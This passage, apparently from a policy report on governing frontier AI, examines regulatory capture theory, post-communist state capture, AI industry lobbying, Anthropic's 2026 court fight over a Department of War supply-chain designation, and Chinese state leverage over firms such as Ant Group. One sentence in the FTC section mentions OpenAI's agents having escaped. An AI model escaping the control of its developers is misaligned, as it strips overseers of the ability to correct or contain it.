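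Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He based it on two uncertain steps, each with about a 40% chance of happening, which multiply to 16% before accounting for the other steps. He then said the figure should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the president. The estimate mainly shows that someone who has studied the subject closely thinks a coup is unlikely but considers the danger serious.

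## How companies capture the governments that regulate them

A company can gain power over a government without a coup, by getting it to write the rules the company wants. Most plans for dividing control over frontier AI depend on a regulator that can inspect models, refuse licences or stop a dangerous project. If companies steer that regulator, it will protect them instead of restraining them. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how often this happens, which they call regulatory capture. In the debate over AI, some people cite it as a reason to nationalise the companies, and others as a reason not to regulate them.

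### Why four companies can beat 130 million households

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will not work for a common goal, even if they all want it, unless someone forces them to or rewards them for it. Each member benefits from success whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to make acting worthwhile.

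Suppose a rule would be worth $250 million to each of four AI companies and would cost each of 130 million households $8 in higher prices. The companies would gain $1 billion and the households would lose $1.04 billion, so the country would be $40 million worse off. One company could spend $20 million on lobbying for the rule and still come out $230 million ahead, even if the other three paid nothing. A household has no comparable reason to fight the rule. Reading the proposal would take an evening, which most people value at more than $8, and one letter to Congress would probably change nothing. If every household gave $1 to a campaign against the rule, the campaign would have $130 million. But a household that gave nothing would save the same $8 if the campaign won, so each would rather let the others pay.

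The number of companies matters too. If 4,000 companies shared the $1 billion, each would get $250,000, and none would pay for a $20 million campaign alone. According to Olson, even small groups usually do less than would be best for them, because whoever pays gets only part of the benefit. The largest member tends to pay more than its share. Large groups can organise if they can make membership compulsory, as trade unions often do, or offer members something else, as farm organisations have done by selling insurance.

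Consumers do sometimes win, though. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) describes the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull's reply to Olson, which is that weak, scattered groups can have a political advantage. He thinks the harder task is persuading legislators that a demand is legitimate, and that the public's demands often look more legitimate than an industry's. This matters for AI because a company that asks for a favour has to explain why it would be good for everyone else.

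### What industries want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler described regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state has the legal power to compel people, and industries give political parties votes and money in exchange for the use of that power. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to support an opponent, while few voters will notice that the refusal saved them money. People have associated the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

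An industry might ask the state for four things: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer barriers to cash, because new competitors would enter to share a subsidy. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost the public $5 billion a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them if they had not had to share it with new refineries. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

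AI companies that followed this pattern would want public money for data centres, a training licence that newcomers struggle to get, and restrictions on free downloadable models. They could present the licence and the restrictions as safety measures, and some of these might really improve safety.

Stigler's evidence is less sweeping than his thesis. He studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds on lorries serving a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on those that served two or more and so competed with the railway. But across the country, states allowed heavier loads where farmers owned many lorries and where roads were good. Stigler also tried to predict when states would license occupations such as barbers and lawyers, and admitted that the results were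 not robust.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, revised the theory in 1976 by giving voters more weight. In his model, a politician wants as much support as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit and falls as customers pay more. If M is support, p is the price and π is profit, the politician picks the price at which

∂M/∂π × dπ/dp = −∂M/∂p

A politician who lets the price rise slightly gains support from the extra profit and loses support among customers. At the price a monopolist would choose, a slight increase brings no extra profit but still annoys customers. The politician therefore sets the price below that level, and the industry gets only part of what it wants.

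In the four-company example, a politician might grant a weaker rule that costs each household $4. If the companies asked for one that cost $800 per household, voters would notice and a rival candidate would campaign against it. Peltzman's version explains why industries often win small, obscure favours but lose large public fights. It also suggests that the companies have most to gain from technical details that few voters read about, such as who pays an evaluator.

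Peltzman later added that a rule can protect the public and the largest companies at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American law requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 made banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business. An AI safety law that would hurt small developers is therefore not necessarily bad.

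### Capture without bribes

A regulator can come to serve an industry without taking its money. AI regulators are especially prone to this, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who realise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies. Even honest advice can leave out whatever the companies have not thought to question.

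Hiring experts would help, but private companies pay more. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that only people close to frontier development may be able to foresee some risks, yet relying on them gives companies control over what the regulator knows. A training run costs so much that even a well-staffed agency may have to study a model on the developer's computers with the developer's help.

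Officials may also adopt the industry's point of view. In 1892 a railway president asked Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, about abolishing the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney advised against it, writing that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that as it got older it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Something similar could happen to AI evaluators who work inside a company for years, as Amodei proposes. They would see more than a visiting inspector, but they would be checking their own colleagues and friends.

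Job moves can have a similar effect. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice-president at Comcast, a cable company the commission regulated, just over a year after casting pivotal votes for decisions that suited the industry. The hope of such a job can influence an official even if no one has offered one. On the other hand, an official might try to impress future employers by being a tough and skilful regulator. Long bans on such moves would also make it harder for an agency to hire the experts it lacks.

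### Buying laws after communism

The most detailed evidence that companies can buy laws comes from the former Soviet bloc. The worry there was state capture, in which companies shape laws and state decisions through payments or privileged access. *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, defined it more narrowly, counting only illicit payments to officials. The paper distinguished state capture from "influence", where a company shapes the rules without such payments, and from "administrative corruption", where a company pays officials to bend existing rules.

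In the summer of 1999, interviewers questioned owners and senior managers of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries, including 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 552 in Russia. They asked whether six kinds of corruption had significantly affected the firm's business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal judgments and commercial judgments, the misuse of central bank funds, and illegal payments to political parties. A country's capture index was the share of firms that said yes, averaged across the six questions. It ranged from 6% in Uzbekistan and 7% in Hungary and Slovenia to 41% in Azerbaijan, with Russia at 32%. The researchers also identified "captor" firms, whose managers reported that firms like theirs paid officials to influence the content of rules.

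| Average real sales growth over three years | Captor firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| High-capture countries | 31.1% | 8.3% |
| Low-capture countries | 13.0% | 20.9% |

Firms gained from buying laws only in countries where officials sold many of them. Hellman and colleagues' estimates imply that, after accounting for differences such as size and industry, the firms that bought laws ("captors") did better than others once a country's capture index passed about 19%. Their gains came at other firms' expense. Sales grew by 11.1% on average in high-capture countries, compared with 21.4% in low-capture ones. In *State Capture in Transition*, a submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, Hellman and Kaufmann wrote that captors in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to report that their property rights had become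 more secure.

Growth might cause capture instead of resulting from it, if officials demand money from successful firms. The researchers tested this by predicting whether a firm was a captor from its age and how insecure its property had been earlier, and got similar but less precise estimates. The test isn't conclusive, since both factors could affect growth in other ways. The sample also contained few of the business empires associated with oligarchs. It mostly shows smaller firms buying protection that the state should have given to everyone.

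### What happened to Russia's tycoons

Russia's oligarchs acquired some of their most valuable assets through the loans-for-shares deals of 1995. Boris Yeltsin's government needed money and borrowed it from a few banks, giving them shares in major state companies as security. When the government failed to repay, the banks generally sold the shares to buyers connected to them. Banks also ran many of the auctions that decided who could lend, and excluded some rival bidders. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, gained 45% of the oil company Yukos for a loan of $159 million. Within two years, Yukos was worth several billion dollars on the stock market. The oligarchs also helped pay for Yeltsin's re-election campaign in 1996.

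*Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* records that President Putin told business leaders in July 2000 that they had largely formed the state themselves. After that, tycoons could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, funded opposition parties anyway. The authorities arrested him in October 2003 and demanded more than $27 billion in back taxes from Yukos. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production business to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought a few days later. An international arbitration tribunal found in 2014 that the main purpose of the tax campaign had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets.

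Capture made the tycoons rich but gave them no lasting protection. In the 1999 survey, 27% of Russian firms said the sale of commercial court judgments significantly affected them. A company can benefit from such courts while it is the highest bidder, but they offer little help against a president who controls the judges. Independent courts would have hindered the loans-for-shares deals and, later, the seizure of Yukos.

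Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev report that in Russian regions where companies had captured more of the state, firms without political influence stagnated, small businesses lost ground and governments collected less tax. A weaker tax base and corrupt courts left the public with little protection against either the tycoons or the government that later brought them under control.

American AI companies work under much stronger courts and a freer press, so Russia's experience doesn't predict theirs. But it does show that companies can influence a state without checking its power. If a developer wins favours from officials, a later president may be able to use the same informal power against it.

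### What would count as proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think that people allege capture far more often than they show it. Regulation always makes some people richer, so anyone who looks for a group that benefits will find one. They give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once large firms had met the limits, they stopped asking for changes, and an economist concluded that they wanted to keep newcomers out. But the rules might have lasted because the public liked them or because American laws are hard to change. Even Olney, in the letter that scholars have quoted for decades, only predicted that the railways could capture the commission.

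They propose a three-part standard. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. Explain what the public interest requires, in a way that others could challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler had cited for keeping out new airlines, comes closest to a proven case of capture in the United States. Even there, Carpenter and Moss question the evidence that airlines caused the policy. Russia's loans-for-shares deals come closer. Vladimir Potanin, a banker who profited from the deals, had proposed them to the cabinet himself, and excluding rival bidders is hard to explain as a way to raise money for the state.

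Capture also has degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it. Imagine an AI testing law that would prevent $10 billion of damage a year at a cost of $1 billion. If lobbying weakened it so that it prevented only $4 billion, the public would lose $6 billion a year in protection, but the capture would still be weak because the law's benefits would exceed its cost. Later in the book, they write that the old picture of large companies always buying their regulators is increasingly hard to reconcile with reality.

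Requiring proof of intent is a demanding standard because companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. It will miss some real cases of capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept. That is reasonable for historians judging what happened to an agency, but people designing a new one should take precautions without waiting for proof. For example, they can require officials to publish their meetings with companies before anyone has shown that the agency is captured.

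### Whether AI companies have captured policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said that industry influences which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten pointed to influence over academic research and nine to control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler had worried about rules that keep out competitors.

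The interviews help identify what to look for, but they record opinions about influence and don't show that it changed a particular law. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study, maps the industry's tactics and recommends binding rules for contact between companies and officials, like those campaigners have sought for the tobacco industry. The study is better evidence of which tactics companies use than of what those tactics achieve.

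AI companies and their investors have quickly increased their political spending. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes what it considers excessive state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

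These sums are small compared with the companies' valuations, as Olson's theory would predict if a few companies each stand to gain a great deal from one law. But unlike the four companies in the example, these donors are backing opposite policies, so voters can hear each side's criticism of the other. Their disagreement gives less protection when all the developers want the same thing, such as cheap electricity or limits on their legal liability.

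Other industries could also capture an AI regulator, perhaps by persuading it to ban a cheap and safe service that competes with them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies whose work AI threatens.

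David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" a year after accusing Anthropic of pursuing that strategy. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the plan can't yet be capture, because Congress has not passed it and no policy has changed. Sacks's charge makes more sense as a warning about what the law would do.

The warning about regulatory capture has some support in Anthropic's case. Anthropic is trying to influence policy, since it has drafted a bill and taken it to Congress. It would also benefit if compliance costs discouraged new competitors. But its proposed size thresholds would exempt most newcomers, and its proposed wait before using a much more capable model for research could reduce its own lead. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have chosen a different rule.

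The charge of capture better fits two less prominent provisions of the draft bill, which would override some state AI laws and let developers pay their own evaluators. Both would make things easier for the companies. If Congress adopted them over the objections of independent experts, and records showed that the companies had insisted on them, that would be some evidence of capture. Even then, the capture might be weak, since a law with those flaws could still stop a dangerous model.

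The same test applies to Sacks's side, since deregulation warrants as much suspicion of capture as regulation does. Trump's repeal of his predecessor's AI order in January 2025 moved policy in a direction that many developers and investors wanted. But his party had promised the repeal in its election platform, so industry pressure isn't the only explanation.

### Would nationalisation cure it?

If the government owned the developers outright, they would have no private shareholders to enrich and could no longer pay for election campaigns. Officials would also have fewer well-paid jobs to move into, although contractors and chipmakers could still offer some. A partial stake would change much less. The other owners would still have reasons to lobby, and the government would gain a financial interest of its own.

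State ownership of AI developers would not give regulators more expertise. The people who understood the models would work for a state developer instead of a private one, and the regulator would still depend on what they chose to tell it. The developer and the regulator might also answer to the same president, who would be embarrassed by a report that the national AI project was unsafe. Congress even made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

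In the post-communist survey, state-owned firms were more likely than private ones to say they could shape laws without illicit payments. Hellman and colleagues attribute this to their formal ties with the state and frequent dealings with officials. New private firms were more likely to pay, partly to compete with these well-connected rivals. Of the 343 firms that either had influence or paid for laws, only 21 did both. Much of the state firms' influence came from decades of central planning, which a new American state AI project would not inherit, but it would soon have close ties of its own if the army and the tax office came to depend on its models.

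A state-owned developer could use its influence over the government to ask for a larger budget, weaker safety tests or protection from private competitors. Its managers might sincerely believe these would serve the country. Capture would be harder to prove than with a private company, because there would be fewer payments to trace and the government could classify the discussions.

Measured capture can also be low where people have very little power. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored 8% and 6% on the survey's index, close to the scores of Hungary and Slovenia. The researchers suggest that the two countries scored low because their private sectors were small and their governments highly authoritarian, so there was little for private firms to capture. Nationalisation could also lower a country's score by shrinking its private sector, without giving voters any more say.

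Hellman and Kaufmann found that, among countries reforming their economies at a similar pace, those with more civil liberties had much less state capture. They recommend competition in the economy and for political influence. For AI, that would mean letting outside groups with their own funding and technical staff see what a developer tells its regulator and challenge the regulator in court, whether the developer is a company such as Anthropic or a government laboratory.

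## How governments put pressure on AI companies

A private company can turn down a government contract, criticise a minister in public and go to court, whereas a state-owned laboratory takes orders from the officials who fund it. Anthropic did all three in 2026, and its dispute with the US Department of War is the best evidence so far of how much independence private ownership gives an AI developer.

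### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

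In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

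Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the supply chain label implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces, while using the Act implies that it is essential to them.

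Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

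The paperwork came afterwards, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that the company had aired the dispute in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connect the executive's questioning with the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

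### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
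| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin thought the evidence suggested it would not have. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised its work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. In his memo, Michael gave the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the higher risk.

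She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by blacklisting it without notice. With notice, the company could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo. Claude does not change once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off remotely. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Government lawyers eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

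Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at adversaries planning sabotage, not suppliers that openly insist on contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and she found no sign that he had. Department rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, an argument the Supreme Court had accepted against Truman's steel seizure in 1952. She also stressed that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

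The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. In their view, Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, and the restrictions had already blocked government users' requests more than once. They wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but this did not help its case because the department will need newer versions, which Anthropic will also train.

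The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of that advocacy. On the question of notice, it found that the need for speed allowed the department to act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. The department had sent its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it in June, so an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

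Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts intended to subvert a system. Bot Mutiny reports that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

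Henderson's warning points to the main weakness of the majority's reading. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's arrangement with the military, as Ball describes it, depends on such refusals. If training a refusal counts as manipulation whatever the reason, the secretary could choose nearly any AI supplier to designate. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats.

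The majority has a serious point about dependence. An army that builds its systems around a model has to trust whoever trains the next version, and testing may not reveal every refusal before the model is used in battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. But the uncertainty is a good reason to buy another model, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, and a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

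On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

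### What the law required and what companies did

Some of the government's most damaging orders had little or no legal force. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic is the clearest case. Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed it, but they would not agree to a court order against it and said the department would "take action as needed". Lin saw that the ban could still work because the department has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly stop hiring any that kept working with Anthropic.

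| Government step | What it legally required | How companies reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Agencies had to stop using Claude; private companies had no duty to | One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Nothing, since he had no power to issue it | More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions |
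| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic could not supply national security systems | Defence contractors reviewed their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The department and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's systems | Lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic altogether |

Even the formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the website of the law firm Wiley, lists what the Justice Department told the San Francisco court about the 2010 law. The department said contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, and could even use it, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a military system. The post had appeared to forbid all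 of these uses.

Those assurances don't cover the 2018 law, and the September ruling made contractors more cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. For a contractor with one large military customer and a choice of several AI models, dropping Claude is cheaper than paying a lawyer to find out whether the contractor may keep using it.

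Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Judge Lin's preliminary order prevented much of that loss. It came on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court but still long enough for customers to leave.

### Early access, Fable 5 and the subpoenas

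President Trump's executive order of June 2026 covers voluntary government access to AI models before their release, so developers can legally refuse. A president would have trouble going much further alone, since a comprehensive licensing scheme would almost always need Congress.

A developer may still feel that it has little choice. It wants government contracts, permission to sell abroad and sympathetic treatment from regulators, and it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic gave officials early access to a model before the order existed. In April, weeks after the president had told agencies to stop using its products, it briefed several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. It later gave government partners access and spent its own money helping to secure critical software. Anthropic had good reasons to do this apart from any pressure, because Mythos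 could find weaknesses in the software that governments rely on. Such reasons make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has volunteered or given in to pressure.

Voluntary access is also a weak check on the companies. A developer with something to hide can decline, or give officials access too late to test the model properly. A legal duty to provide access would apply equally to all companies, whether or not the government favoured them, and a court could decide what the duty covered.

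The temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5, which the People's Policy Project describes as a shutdown by Trump, was more forceful. It is unclear how far Anthropic complied because the law required it and how far because it wanted to avoid another fight. Either way, a short restriction is hard to challenge because officials may lift it before the company can file a case and persuade a judge, and the company may then prefer not to pursue it. Courts are much better at stopping a permanent ban like Hegseth's.

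The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, used an older and more regular power, the subpoena. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

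A subpoena obliges a company to hand over evidence, but it is not a finding of guilt or an order to change a product. If the company refuses, the commission has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Even so, Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. A company may make such changes early, hoping the commission will leave it alone.

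There are sound reasons for this investigation. After OpenAI's agents escaped that summer, the public needs someone with the power to demand the records. But the commission has become less independent of the president because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. One part of the government is now punishing Anthropic for restricting its model too much, while another is asking whether its safeguards are good enough. Each demand may be reasonable by itself, but together they give officials grounds to act against a developer whether it tightens or loosens its restrictions.

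### Government shares in AI companies

A government can gain influence over a company by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025, the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

President Trump spoke in June 2026 about the government taking shares in AI companies. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It is not clear whether anything came of the offer. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so a 5% stake would give the government almost no say in how the company trains or sells its models. It would give the government a reason to want OpenAI to do well, but it is far less than the half that Senator Sanders wants to take.

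Suppose government testers found a problem in a new OpenAI model, and fixing it would delay the release and cut the company's value by a tenth. The government's shares would lose about $4.3 billion. That is a tiny part of the federal budget and should not sway a careful Treasury official, but a president who had announced the deal as a triumph would not want the shares to fall and might pressure the testers.

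If the government owned a stake in only one developer, it would have a worse conflict of interest in procurement. When the Department of War dropped Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to replace it. If the government had owned part of OpenAI, it would have been declaring one company a security risk while profiting from its replacement. Anthropic would have had another argument in court, and judges would have found it harder to accept the department's national security claims.

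If the government owned the same share of every AI developer, it would have no reason to favour one of them, but it would still have the interest in lighter rules that Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn about. It could reduce this conflict of interest by giving up its voting rights and placing the shares in an independent fund whose managers have no contact with regulators. Congress would have to protect those managers from dismissal, because otherwise the same president would still supervise the fund, the agencies that buy AI and the agencies that regulate it.

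### How China steers private developers

Chinese officials have more ways to influence a private developer than American officials do, and fewer obstacles to using them. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. The United States has no equivalent requirement. Chinese officials may block the launch of a chatbot if they object to its answers about Chinese politics, so companies censor their models before an official asks.

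The Chinese Communist Party also works inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. In some companies the branch mostly holds meetings and study sessions. It also gives managers a regular way to learn what the party wants without a written order that anyone could publish or challenge.

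Small special shares, often called golden shares, give the state a role on a company's board. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the private company that makes TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. The investor gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which a 1% investor would not normally have. This lets the state see and vote on the company's decisions for very little money, whereas OpenAI's reported offer would have given the US government a large investment and little control.

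Governments can also use procurement to put pressure on AI companies. A developer that wants Chinese agencies to use its models, as they use DeepSeek's, has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. American agencies also use procurement this way, as they did with Anthropic, but an American developer can survive without the state's approval more easily than a Chinese one.

Ant Group, the financial technology company that runs the payment app Alipay, shows what can happen when a Chinese entrepreneur defies the authorities. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, more than any previous stock market listing. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese regulators of stifling innovation and the country's banks of behaving like pawnshops. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's top executives,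 and published draft rules that would make its online lending much more expensive. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, saying Ant might no longer qualify because of the regulatory changes. Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing, apologised to investors and promised to cooperate.

Regulators had a legitimate worry about Ant. It arranged a huge volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have taken most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. An American regulator might also have wanted Ant to hold more capital. But officials had known about the loans for years and had approved the listing weeks earlier, and they stopped it ten days after the speech.

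Ant agreed in 2021 to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. That July regulators fined the company and its subsidiaries about $1 billion. Ant stayed in private hands throughout, but the state had changed who controlled it, how it did business and whether it could sell shares.

### Which checks held

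Anthropic also criticised the government shortly before a stock-market listing, but it completed the listing in November 2026, two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit. Courts account for much of the difference between its outcome and Ant's. Judge Lin blocked the broadest orders within weeks, and the administration appealed her ruling without asking for an emergency stay. Ant never sued. Chinese judges answer to the party, so a company that took the party to court would have expected to lose and make its position worse.

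American courts gave the government considerable leeway. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war. If the September ruling stands, a future secretary will be able to use the 2018 law without showing that a supplier meant harm. Court challenges worked well against a broad, improvised ban but have so far failed against a narrower one based on a statute.

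Public exposure worked better as a check on the government. Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to produce its reasons, so the public could read the thin memo, the friendly email that followed it and the officials' changing explanations. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen groups filed briefs supporting the company, including former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while one person, Joel Thayer, filed a brief supporting the government. In China, nobody could force regulators to publish how they had decided to stop Ant Group's listing, and its founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view for months.

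Competition had mixed effects in the United States. Anthropic had enough private customers to survive the loss of military work, which a company with only one buyer could not have done. But competition made its refusal less effective, because the department could turn to OpenAI. Thompson's prediction that a state would either destroy an independent AI company or make it submit has not come true, although the state did find an alternative to the company.

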